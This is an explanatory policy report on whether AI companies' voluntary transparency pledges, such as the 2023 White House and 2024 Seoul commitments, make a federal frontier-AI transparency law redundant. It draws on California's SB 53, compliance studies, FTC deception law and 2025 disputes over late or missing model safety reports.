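# Whether voluntary transparency commitments by AI companies make a federal transparency law redundant

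## What the companies promise, what a federal law would require, and what "redundant" means

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic train some of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models in the world. Each publishes a policy on how it will deal with severe risks from its models, along with reports on how it tested particular models. No US federal statute requires them to publish either. Several bills before Congress would, and people have disagreed for some years about whether such a law would add anything to what the companies already do.

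### The basic terms

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Legislators need a more precise definition, and California adopted one in September 2025 in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the act in a public archive of AI legislation, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including those used in later rounds of training. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as examples of companies the act covers.

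A *safety framework* is a company's published policy on how it will assess and reduce severe risks. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and the Frontier Safety Framework of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Frameworks usually rely on thresholds. The company names a dangerous capability, such as giving someone expert-level help with a biological weapon, tests new models for it, and commits to certain safeguards if a model has it. SB 53 sets a high bar for severity, covering risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with such a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

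A *system card*, or model card, is a document that a company publishes with a model to report how it tested the model, what the tests found and what safeguards the model has. Anthropic publishes them for its Claude models. To check whether a company kept to its framework, which sets out what it intends to do with any model, an outsider has to compare the framework with the card.

*Internal deployment* is a company's own use of a model it has not released, such as when its engineers use the model to write software. Companies publish system cards when they release models, so a model used only internally may never get one. AGORA's text of SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so internal use does not trigger a public report. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use,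 every three months or on another reasonable schedule, but the public does not see these summaries.

A *voluntary commitment* is a public promise that no statute requires and that the company can change or withdraw. The newest is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed with the White House in September 2026. On December 3 the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing.

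A *transparency statute*, such as SB 53, requires developers to disclose information but does not itself decide which models they may release. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the reasoning behind it. Because the companies hold much of the expertise, the law lets them design their own risk management, but it requires them to disclose the evidence for it and gives public bodies the means to check. A licensing law goes further. For example, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

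A federal transparency statute would probably resemble SB 53. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a June 2026 proposal that would require large developers to publish a framework and all frontier developers to publish transparency reports. Developers would also have to report any *critical safety incident* to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. A critical safety incident is a serious event involving a frontier model, such as a loss of control that injures someone. The proposal goes beyond disclosure by adding outside audits.

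*Preemption* occurs when federal law overrides state law. Because of it, a federal transparency law could remove duties as well as add them. If Congress passed one with a preemption clause, a company might no longer have any duties under California's SB 53. The White House's legislative recommendations of March 2026 sought a light national framework that would displace state AI laws, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

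### The two claims

One side argues that the leading developers already publish their safety frameworks and test results, so a federal law requiring them to do so would add little.

Supporters of a federal law argue that a company can stop making voluntary disclosures, and may want to once its models grow more powerful and complex or competition increases. They say only a statute would keep the disclosures in place.

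Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a federal transparency standard in a New York Times essay in June 2025. Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* attacked the essay as self-serving. In July, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) argued that a law would stop companies from withdrawing their voluntary disclosures.

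The parties disagree less about what the companies publish than about whether it makes a law redundant. In SB 53, the California legislature found that the major developers had already made the publication of frameworks "an industry best practice". In the same finding, it called mandatory reporting necessary because "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". So someone can accept that the companies publish a good deal and still deny that a law would be redundant.

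### Four senses of "redundant"

Put as an argument, the claim of redundancy looks like this:

1. The leading developers already publish frameworks and test results.
2. A federal transparency law would require developers to publish frameworks and test results.
3. Therefore the law would change little.

The conclusion does not follow from the two premises alone. It needs at least four more, which serve here as tests: the companies publish what the law would require (content), every company the law would cover publishes it (coverage), a company that fails to publish it would face about the same consequences with or without the law (force), and the companies will keep publishing it (durability). Each of these can be true while the others are false, and each gives "redundant" a different meaning.

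*Content* concerns what the companies disclose. The test is applied by comparing a company's documents with the text of a law and looking for gaps. The overlap with SB 53 is large by design, since a developer can meet its duty to publish a transparency report by putting the required information in a system card. CSIS observes that the state proposals that became law were the modest ones that mirror industry practice. But even when two companies both publish test results, readers can be unable to compare them. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025), a digital-rights group, complained that developers use different technical methods to assess the same capability or risk. A law that standardised the methods would therefore add something even if every company already published its results. SB 53 prescribes the subjects a framework must address but leaves the choice of tests to the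 developer.

*Coverage* concerns which companies disclose. A promise binds, at most, the company that made it, whereas a statute applies to anyone who meets its definition, including companies that never promised anything or do not exist yet. Anthropic suggested, as an example, an annual revenue threshold on the order of $100 million. California set the threshold for its fuller duties at $500 million. A developer with $200 million in revenue and a model above the computing threshold would exceed Anthropic's example threshold, but in California it would owe only the shorter transparency report (with items such as release date, languages and intended uses) and could leave out its assessments of catastrophic risk.

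*Force* concerns what follows a breach. Under SB 53, a large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A bill analysis from the California Legislature lists failure to comply with the developer's own framework among the violations, so the law turns a company's own promises into legal duties. The White House accord has nothing comparable. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that the government announced no enforcement mechanism. The difference is still one of degree. A company that breaks a public promise may lose customers or staff, and if it misled people, it may face action from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. A $1 million penalty is also at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of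 any company large enough to incur it.

*Durability* concerns whether a company can withdraw the practice. CDT called purely voluntary commitments to transparency "inherently unstable", arguing that companies' willingness to honour them may change with their business incentives. A law can make disclosure durable without doing the same for the safeguards disclosed. SB 53, for example, lets a large developer weaken its framework as long as it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Statutes are not permanent either, since a legislature can repeal them and Congress can preempt a state's.

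A reader with the documents and a bill could settle the content test in a few days. Testing durability takes years of records, and even then past conduct is a limited guide to what a company will do with a much more capable model. Whether a law is redundant is also a separate question from whether it is a good law. A law could require only things that companies don't already do and still do more harm than good. Reason's objection, that regulation would shield established firms from competition, is about whether the law would be good.

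### A hygiene rating in the window

Food hygiene ratings in the United Kingdom offer a simple comparison, because displaying them is voluntary in England and compulsory in Wales and Northern Ireland. Under a common scheme, restaurants and other food businesses receive a rating from 0 (urgent improvement necessary) to 5 (very good) and a sticker showing it. Welsh businesses have had to display their rating by law since 2013 and Northern Irish ones since 2016, according to the Food Standards Agency, which runs the scheme with local authorities.

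An English restaurant that has earned a 5 and put the sticker in its window displays the same information the Welsh law would require. Such stickers are mostly accurate. The Food Standards Agency's 2025 audit found that, in each of the three countries, 95% of the outlets displaying a sticker showed a rating that matched the official database. But *Food hygiene rating probe prompts mandatory display calls* (Food Safety News, 2024) describes how BBC reporters in east London found inaccurate ratings at businesses ranging from small restaurants to the supermarket chain Sainsbury's.

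Coverage is a separate problem, because a sticker at one business gives customers no information about another that doesn't display one. In 2025, about 70% of English businesses displayed a rating. An earlier audit, reported by the training firm High Speed Training, found that 33% of businesses in England displayed no rating, compared with 13% in Northern Ireland and 9% in Wales. English businesses with middling scores displayed them less often than those with a 5. The sticker was up at 77% of businesses with a 5, 43% of those with a 4 and 39% of those with a 3. Asking the owners would not have helped much, because businesses reported displaying their ratings more often than they did, according to Food Safety News' *Upward trend of hygiene rating display continues in England* (2025).

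Suppose inspectors return to the restaurant and cut its rating to 2. A Welsh owner must display the new rating, but an English owner can remove the old sticker and display nothing without breaking any display rule, so voluntary display lacks both force and durability. Even so, display in England rose by 17 percentage points between 2017 and 2024 without a legal requirement, and the dip from 72% to 70% the following year was not statistically significant. A voluntary practice can spread and last for years even though every participant can abandon it when the news turns bad. Finding out how many do requires observation.

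The comparison is too favorable to AI companies in one respect, because inspectors decide a restaurant's hygiene rating, whereas an AI developer chooses most of its own tests, runs them and writes up the results.

### US law in December 2026

Congress has passed no transparency statute for frontier AI. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted one, and California's took effect on January 1, 2026, so state law now requires some of the disclosures that companies once made by choice. In Congress, eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By December 4, Hashim and colleagues had counted three serious bills on frontier AI, none of which would preempt stronger state laws.

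## 2023 and 2024: the White House and Seoul pledges, and how far they were kept

AI companies' current voluntary disclosures stem partly from promises they made to governments in 2023 and 2024. Researchers and watchdog groups have since checked how many the companies kept.

### The White House commitments

On July 21, 2023, the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight voluntary commitments. Another eight companies, including Nvidia and IBM, signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Under the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the version for the September group, each company promised to:

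1. test its models, internally and with outside experts, for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks (a practice known as red-teaming);
2. work toward sharing information about risks with other companies and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft and insider threats;
4. reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses;
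5. develop watermarks or other means for users to recognize AI-generated audio and images;
6. report publicly on its models' capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses;
7. prioritize research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

The sixth commitment comes closest to what a transparency statute requires. Companies had to publish a report with every significant new model they released to the public, covering the safety evaluations they had run, the model's significant limitations, its effects on societal risks, and the results of adversarial testing. A company could leave out findings on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible, and under the text, nobody else had a role in that decision.

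A scope clause limited the commitments about particular models to models "more powerful than the current most advanced model produced by the company". A developer could therefore release a smaller, cheaper version of its best model to millions of users without having to report on it. Nor would it have to report on a stronger model that it used only internally, since the sixth commitment covers public releases.

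The July version, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), had applied to models more powerful than the "current industry frontier" and gave GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 as examples of that frontier. If "current" meant July 2023, the commitments would cover nearly every major model of the following years, but if it meant the date of each release, they would cover only a model more powerful than every competitor's.

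In a second clause, the companies said they intended the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". In the preface to the July version, the White House called the pledges "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and wrote that managing the risks of AI would require new laws. The government thus presented the pledges as a step toward legislation, and the companies signed a text that anticipated regulation. This counts against treating the pledges as a substitute for a statute, though expectations in 2023 cannot settle whether a law would add anything in 2026.

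The clause is also unclear about which regulations count. California's SB 53 overlaps heavily with the promise to publish reports, but it is a state law and doesn't cover watermarks. A company could argue that its White House commitments have now expired or that they still apply.

### The reaction in Congress

Senators welcomed the pledges but still asked for legislation. Axios reported the following week that Richard Blumenthal had called them "a sound start, but unspecific & voluntary", and insufficient without new laws. Ed Markey and Amy Klobuchar also said that Congress needed to act. Angus King praised the promise to develop watermarks but wanted more. Mark Warner wrote to President Biden asking for stronger commitments covering a wider range of AI products, and added that responsibility ultimately lay with Congress. None of these senators was a Republican. Chuck Schumer, then the majority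 leader, planned to pass a comprehensive AI framework in the "coming months".

Axios had described a similar pattern with social media. Lawmakers would propose a bill, the companies would promise something that seemed to deal with the problem, and the bill would fail. Klobuchar had experienced this with the Honest Ads Act, a bill on online political advertising, when the platforms introduced their own transparency measures.

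If that account is right, a voluntary commitment can stop a law from passing even when the commitment does much less than the law would have. It is hard to know how often this happens, because the same bills also faced party disputes, uninterested leaders and heavy lobbying. On AI, Axios reported that most companies had accepted that some regulation was coming and were approaching lawmakers early to have their ideas considered.

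### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments got 16 companies to agree to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies promised to produce safety frameworks, which the White House commitments had not included. All seven companies that had signed at the White House in July 2023 joined, as did Cohere and IBM from the September group. The other seven were Elon Musk's xAI, Mistral AI from France, Zhipu.ai from China, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates.

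Each company was to publish a framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. Under the text, copied in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the framework had to define thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable unless the company reduced it, explain how the company would keep risks below them, and set out what it would do if a model reached one. In the extreme case, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They also promised to be open about how they carried out these commitments, except where publication would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the public benefit.

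Outsiders could check the Seoul promise more easily than the White House ones, because it required companies to produce a document by a deadline. But it also let companies change their approaches, which "may evolve in the future", as long as they published an update with their reasons. Expert reviewers cited in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) say several have changed course on the promise to stop.

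Ten of the 16 had published a framework by about March 2025, judging by METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. xAI's was still a draft, while Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published nothing similar. IBM had summarized its existing governance practices, and Samsung had a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

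Four more companies joined the commitments after Seoul, and two of them, Magic and Nvidia, published frameworks, bringing the total to twelve. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed the same twelve in December 2025, so none of the companies that missed the deadline had since published a framework. But METR's first comparison, in August 2024, had covered only three frameworks, and the Seoul pledge probably contributed to the increase.

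METR found thresholds, the core of the Seoul promise, in only nine of the twelve frameworks. Those of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia lacked them. Nine frameworks included conditions for halting deployment, and eight included conditions for halting development. The frameworks of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all of these elements. METR recorded whether an element was present, which is a much easier test to meet than whether it was strict enough to constrain anyone.

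The Midas Project (2025), a group that campaigns for AI companies to keep their promises, was harsher. By its count, ten of the original 16 companies had not publicly fulfilled every component of the commitment. It gave six companies an F, and its highest grade was a B- for Anthropic. It also judged all the risk thresholds vague, including OpenAI's and Microsoft's. The grades deserve less weight than METR's list of missing documents because they reflect an advocacy group's standards. Still, a company could publish a framework on time and fall short of what it had promised to put in it, as Meta and xAI did in the Midas Project's view.

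Companies kept some promises late. At the earlier Bletchley Park summit in England in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let government testers examine their models before release. Politico found in April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. By November 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI had both reported that the British and American institutes tested their newest models before launch.

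### Scoring the White House signatories

In August 2025, Wang, Huang and colleagues published the most detailed check on the White House commitments, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, which scored all 16 signatories on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. Because the commitments are loosely worded, the researchers first split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from a phrase in the text. The sixth commitment became seven indicators, covering reports on capabilities, limitations, appropriate uses, inappropriate uses, safety evaluations, societal risks and adversarial testing.

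A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. The researchers disregarded leaks, press reports and outside analyses. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship. They collected blog posts, model cards, research papers and policies by hand, then used an AI search tool to look for documents they had missed.

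Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. Although every question had a yes-or-no answer, they agreed on only 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Wang and colleagues attributed the disagreements mainly to the vague wording of the commitments and to differences in how much detail the companies published. The White House had never specified, for instance, what a company must do to be "protecting children".

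OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3% (25 of the 30 indicators), and Apple, the last company to sign, scored lowest, with 13.3%. This report uses the average of 53.3%, though the abstracts of two versions of the paper give 53% and 54%. The scores for the three companies at the centre of this dispute were as follows:

| Share of indicators met | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Average of all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
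| Red-teaming | 100% | 67% | 100% | 35% |
| Information sharing | 100% | 75% | 100% | 53% |
| Model weight security | 67% | 33% | 67% | 17% or 23% |
| Third-party reporting of weaknesses | 100% | 50% | 100% | 34% |
| Watermarking | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Public reporting | 100% | 86% | 71% | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 50% | 100% | 75% | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 0% | 67% | 67% | 35% |
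| All 30 indicators | 80.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% | 53.3% |

Wang and colleagues report two different averages for model weight security because their paper is inconsistent about Palantir. The average is 17% in the abstract, with 11 companies at zero, and 22.9% in the results section. Palantir is among the zeros in the lower average but has all three security indicators in one of the paper's charts, which accounts for the whole difference. Model weight security was the lowest-scoring commitment by either average.

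The overall average falls to about 47% without the four watermarking indicators. Half of the signatories did not make models that produce audio or images, and most of those companies received full marks on these indicators because they had nothing to watermark.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety, took the top six places. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten signatories. Membership may not have caused the difference. These companies are among the largest developers, with the most staff to write documentation, and membership itself was the main way to earn one of the points for sharing information. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, against 44.6% for the eight that signed in September.

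For a transparency law, the public reporting scores matter more than the totals. Anthropic met all seven public reporting indicators but finished behind OpenAI overall because it scored zero on addressing society's greatest challenges. OpenAI missed the points for reporting limitations and appropriate uses, and Google missed the one for adversarial testing. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market incentives, since a capable model is worth advertising. Only five published safety evaluations: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

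These results support both sides. The three leading companies published most of what they had promised, as the redundancy argument assumes. Most of the other signatories published no safety evaluations, which suggests poor coverage. But the average for all 16 exaggerates the gap that a frontier law would fill, because several signatories, such as Adobe and Salesforce, are known mainly for other software. Wang and colleagues complained that some commitments made little sense for companies that largely do not develop models.

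### What the scores leave out

The study measured disclosure, and only the sixth commitment was a promise to disclose information to the public. For the other seven, a zero could mean that a company had done nothing or that it had acted without disclosing it. Wang and colleagues accept that a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it guards its model weights.

A point could also mislead, because the researchers gave credit for a constructive step even when the company's other conduct worked against it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organizations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

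A missing public report looks more like a broken promise, but the scope clause required a report only from companies that had released a model stronger than the best one they had when they signed.

The scores also cannot show whether the pledges changed what the companies did. There was no comparable measurement from before July 2023, and a company might have published the same documents to impress customers or keep up with rivals. The evidence stops at the end of 2024, so the study gives scores for that date but does not show a trend. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments require each company to report publicly, perhaps six months after signing, on what it had done in response. They praised Anthropic for a web page that matched each of its commitments with the steps it had taken.

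In *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?*, Miller (2024) quoted Ben Buchanan, the Biden White House's special adviser on AI, as saying that the companies had "lived up to" their promise to publish a model card or transparency report with each major new system. This is compatible with the low scores for safety evaluations, because a company can publish a model card with every release and omit the safety tests.

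Former insiders expected the record to get worse. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that serving on the board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta, called voluntary self-regulation "a myth" and noted that the civic integrity and responsible AI teams he had worked on there no longer existed. A few weeks later OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, which shows how much money was involved. Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic had one of the best records, told a meeting of AI safety experts that autumn that mandatory testing of powerful systems would be needed within the next year or so.

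### What the FTC can do about a broken promise

The White House commitments had no enforcement mechanism, but a signatory that broke a commitment could still face action under the FTC's ban on deceptive practices, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's note *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023), a commentary published four days after the announcement, argued the same point at more length and added that state consumer protection laws give the states virtually identical powers.

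The FTC's Policy Statement on Deception (1983) sets out what the agency has to prove in a deception case. A developer might say on its website that it publishes safety test results with every major model, and then release one without them.

The FTC would first need a statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead, but would not have to show that anyone had been misled. The developer's statement is specific enough to be false, and the FTC has previously treated failure to deliver promised services as deceptive. Many of the White House commitments would be harder to use. The 2023 commentary conceded that words such as "developing" and "prioritizing" gave the companies "wiggle room", though it noted that the FTC looks at the overall impression a statement makes on ordinary people.

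The FTC would then have to judge the statement from a reasonable consumer's point of view. It generally does not pursue exaggeration that nobody takes seriously, or honestly held opinions whose limits consumers understand. A boast about being the world's most responsible AI company would probably be safe, unlike a claim to have run a particular test.

Finally, the statement must be material, meaning likely to affect which products consumers buy or how they use them. The FTC presumes that express claims are material and regards safety claims as material, which would help its case. The developer could reply that someone who wants help with emails does not choose a chatbot based on its biological weapons tests. This reply has some merit, because deception law protects customers from being misled, while the severe risks that a safety framework addresses fall mostly on people who may never have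 used the product.

In a 2026 comment to the FTC, the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) argued that a deception case needs a concrete and material misrepresentation, and that AI companies' warnings about errors make it hard to claim that they promised accuracy. ICLE was writing about chatbot answers, but a safety framework full of qualifications would give a company much the same defence.

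There are close precedents outside AI safety. The FTC has brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to comply with Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two programs for transferring Europeans' personal data to the United States. It has also challenged companies that falsely claimed to follow the advertising industry's own rules. Most of its privacy cases ended in settlements, so courts have seldom tested the legal theory behind them. MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises* reports that the agency has warned companies that sell access to AI models that they must keep their commitments to customers "regardless of how or where the commitment was made". However, that warning concerned customers' data.

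The 2023 commentary predicted that the FTC would probably find ways to enforce the White House pledges. More than three years later, the agency does not appear to have brought a case over any AI safety pledge. It had a chance to do so in 2024, when the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a digital rights group, complained to it about OpenAI. The complaint was mainly about the collection of training data, but it also accused the company of falling short on its reporting commitments, as Miller reported.

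The FTC has concentrated on kinds of deception by AI companies other than broken safety pledges. Its earlier initiatives under Chairman Andrew Ferguson dealt largely with exaggerated claims about what AI products can do, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy*. In July 2026 it turned to companies that secretly steer their models' answers. None of this prevents the FTC from bringing a case over a broken safety pledge, but companies deciding whether to keep their pledges have had little reason to expect one.

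Even an active FTC could not hold a company to its promise indefinitely, because the law requires a company's public statements to match its conduct, and the company can comply by changing the statements. If a developer announces that it will no longer publish test results and then doesn't publish them, it has not misled anyone. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) applies the same logic to models whose answers are steered, since a company may avoid deceiving users by being truthful about what its model is meant to do.

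The pledges themselves make withdrawal easier. The Seoul signatories reserved the right to change their approaches. The White House signatories stated only what they intended, so a company that was sincere in 2023 and later changed its mind did not lie.

The FTC would have a better case if the company had never meant to keep the promise, or had concealed the change. Under the 1983 statement, a seller who attracts a buyer through deception may have broken the law even if the buyer learns the truth before paying. A developer would therefore still be at risk if it sold annual subscriptions by citing a safety promise it had already decided to drop, but it would probably be safe if it announced the new policy openly and applied it only to future models.

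## 2025: what the companies published, and what came late or not at all

By 2025, a major new model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google usually came with a safety document. The argument that a federal law would be redundant relies more on this practice than on the pledges of 2023 and 2024. In a few disputed cases, a company published its document late or not at all, and whether it had broken a promise depended on terms nobody had defined.

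### The usual practice

In comments to a California working group in 2025, CDT observed that most information about a new model appeared alongside the model, in a system card. It gave Anthropic's card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet as an example. These are some of the year's best-known releases:

| Model | Release in 2025 | Safety document | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | February | System card | Weeks later |
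| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February | System card | With the release |
| GPT-4.5 | February 27 | System card | Same day |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25 | Model card | 22 days later |
| GPT-4.1 | April 14 | None | Never |
| OpenAI o3 and o4-mini | April | System card | With the release |
| Claude 4 | May | System card | With the release |
| GPT-5.1 | November 12 | Addendum to the GPT-5 card | Same day |

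OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* shows what an outsider can learn from such a document. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The card describes OpenAI's tests for each and reports that an internal safety group found both models below the "High" threshold in all three.

The companies sometimes published more than the White House scope clause clearly required. When OpenAI (2025) released GPT-4.5, it called the model a "research preview" and reported no significant increase in risk over existing models, but issued a system card the same day. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) covered an update whose safety measures were largely the same as GPT-5's. Anthropic released findings from one million consumer conversations with Claude without being required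 to. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, called Anthropic a leader in transparency about how people use its models.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the word "experimental"

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, as "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental", without a model card. In the announcement, *Gemini 2.5*, Kavukcuoglu (2025), Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, called it "our most intelligent AI model" and reported that it had debuted in first place on LMArena, a public leaderboard, by a significant margin. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* criticized the announcement for never mentioning safety.

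On April 2, a Google spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later, Google still had not published a model card, according to Nolan and Kahn (2025) in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*.

Google did not publish its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) until April 16. The next day, Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that an AI governance expert had called the card "meager" and "worrisome". Google wrote in the card that a separate report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon".

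Google published those results in the version of the card it issued on May 9, 45 days after the release. Google's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model may pose a significant risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. Google also sets an alert threshold well below each level as an early warning. Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached none of the critical levels, but it had reached the alert threshold for one of them, which concerns help with cyberattacks. Google concluded that its models might reach that critical level "in the foreseeable future" and was preparing a response that included more frequent testing.

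This was the most important safety finding in the card, and people had been using the model for weeks before they could read it. Google wrote that its tests of the previous generation, Gemini 2.0, had given it confidence that 2.5 was unlikely to reach any critical level, so the delay does not mean that it released the model without considering the danger. It also published more detail than the White House text called for, including how many hacking challenges the March version had solved (on one set, 75 of 76 easy ones and 1 of 13 hard ones).

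Google had promised at the White House to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases" within the scope of the commitments. It could not easily argue that the model was out of scope, because it was advertising the model as ahead of its competitors. The dispute was therefore about what counts as a public release. Google published technical reports only for models that it considered past the experimental stage, according to *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025). If an experimental model is not a public release, Google did not have to publish anything in March, and the April card was early. If a public release is any model that the public can use, a report was due for this one, but the text set no deadline, so Google could say that it kept the promise by publishing three weeks later.

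Google's reading is the weaker of the two. Google announced in *Start building with Gemini 2.5 Pro* that it was moving the model into a "public preview" and charging developers for higher usage limits, while the experimental version stayed free. In a footnote to the May card, it said the model it had called "Preview" would now be called "Experimental (03-25)". That the same model carried both labels suggests they had more to do with the terms of access than with how finished the model was. OpenAI, moreover, published a card for GPT-4.5 even though it called that release a "research preview".

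In the Seoul commitments, Google had promised to explain how outsiders such as governments were involved in assessing its models' risks. When Fortune asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google did not answer, although it had given the British institute earlier Gemini models, Nolan and Kahn reported. In an open letter published in August by the campaign group PauseAI, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of violating the commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). The accusation had no legal consequence because the commitments had no enforcement mechanism.

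### GPT-4.1 and the word "frontier"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on April 14, 2025, at first only to developers who build on its models and not in ChatGPT (Willison, 2025, *GPT-4.1*). It did not publish a system card. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 did not need one because it was not a frontier model.

Still, OpenAI reported that human graders preferred the websites the model built to GPT-4o's 80% of the time. On coding benchmarks, the model also beat GPT-4.5, for which OpenAI had published a system card less than seven weeks earlier.

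Whether OpenAI owed the public a report on GPT-4.1 depends on how one reads the ambiguous White House scope clause. If the "current industry frontier" means the frontier as of July 2023, GPT-4.1 had almost certainly passed it. If the frontier moves with each new model, OpenAI could argue that GPT-4.1 fell outside the clause because stronger models, including its own, were already on the market. The clause also doesn't define "powerful", so it is unclear how to classify a model that is ahead in coding but behind in general reasoning.

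OpenAI had a better case than Google. Its explanation is a natural reading of a clause about the frontier, whereas Google's case depended on treating a model open to the public as not publicly released. But OpenAI's reading leaves a gap for the frequent small updates that, as CDT pointed out, companies increasingly release. Each may be too minor to need a system card, but together they can change a model's capabilities and risks considerably.

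OpenAI filled part of the gap in May, when it added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT and opened a Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page of test results. GPT-4.1 scored 0.40 on a test of short factual questions and 0.63 on questions about people, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand*. Both scores measure accuracy, so they would not help anyone judge whether the model could assist with a biological weapon.

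Anthropic published the results of its risk tests for Claude 4 when it released the model. In 2024 it had also written its own report for the Foundation Model Transparency Index, but in 2025 the index's researchers had to assemble one from public documents. Anthropic did discuss the draft with them at length. No company had promised to take part in the index, so Anthropic did not break a commitment by doing less.

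### Whether transparency declined

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. In the 2025 edition, 34 cover the resources used to build a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and safeguards, and 36 cover its use after release. Two researchers score each indicator separately, and companies can then contest the result.

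There have been three editions. A journal published the paper on the 2025 edition in 2026, under the same title (Wan and colleagues), but no 2026 edition appears to have followed. The earlier scores in this table for individual companies follow from the changes that Wan and colleagues report:

| Score out of 100 | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
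| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
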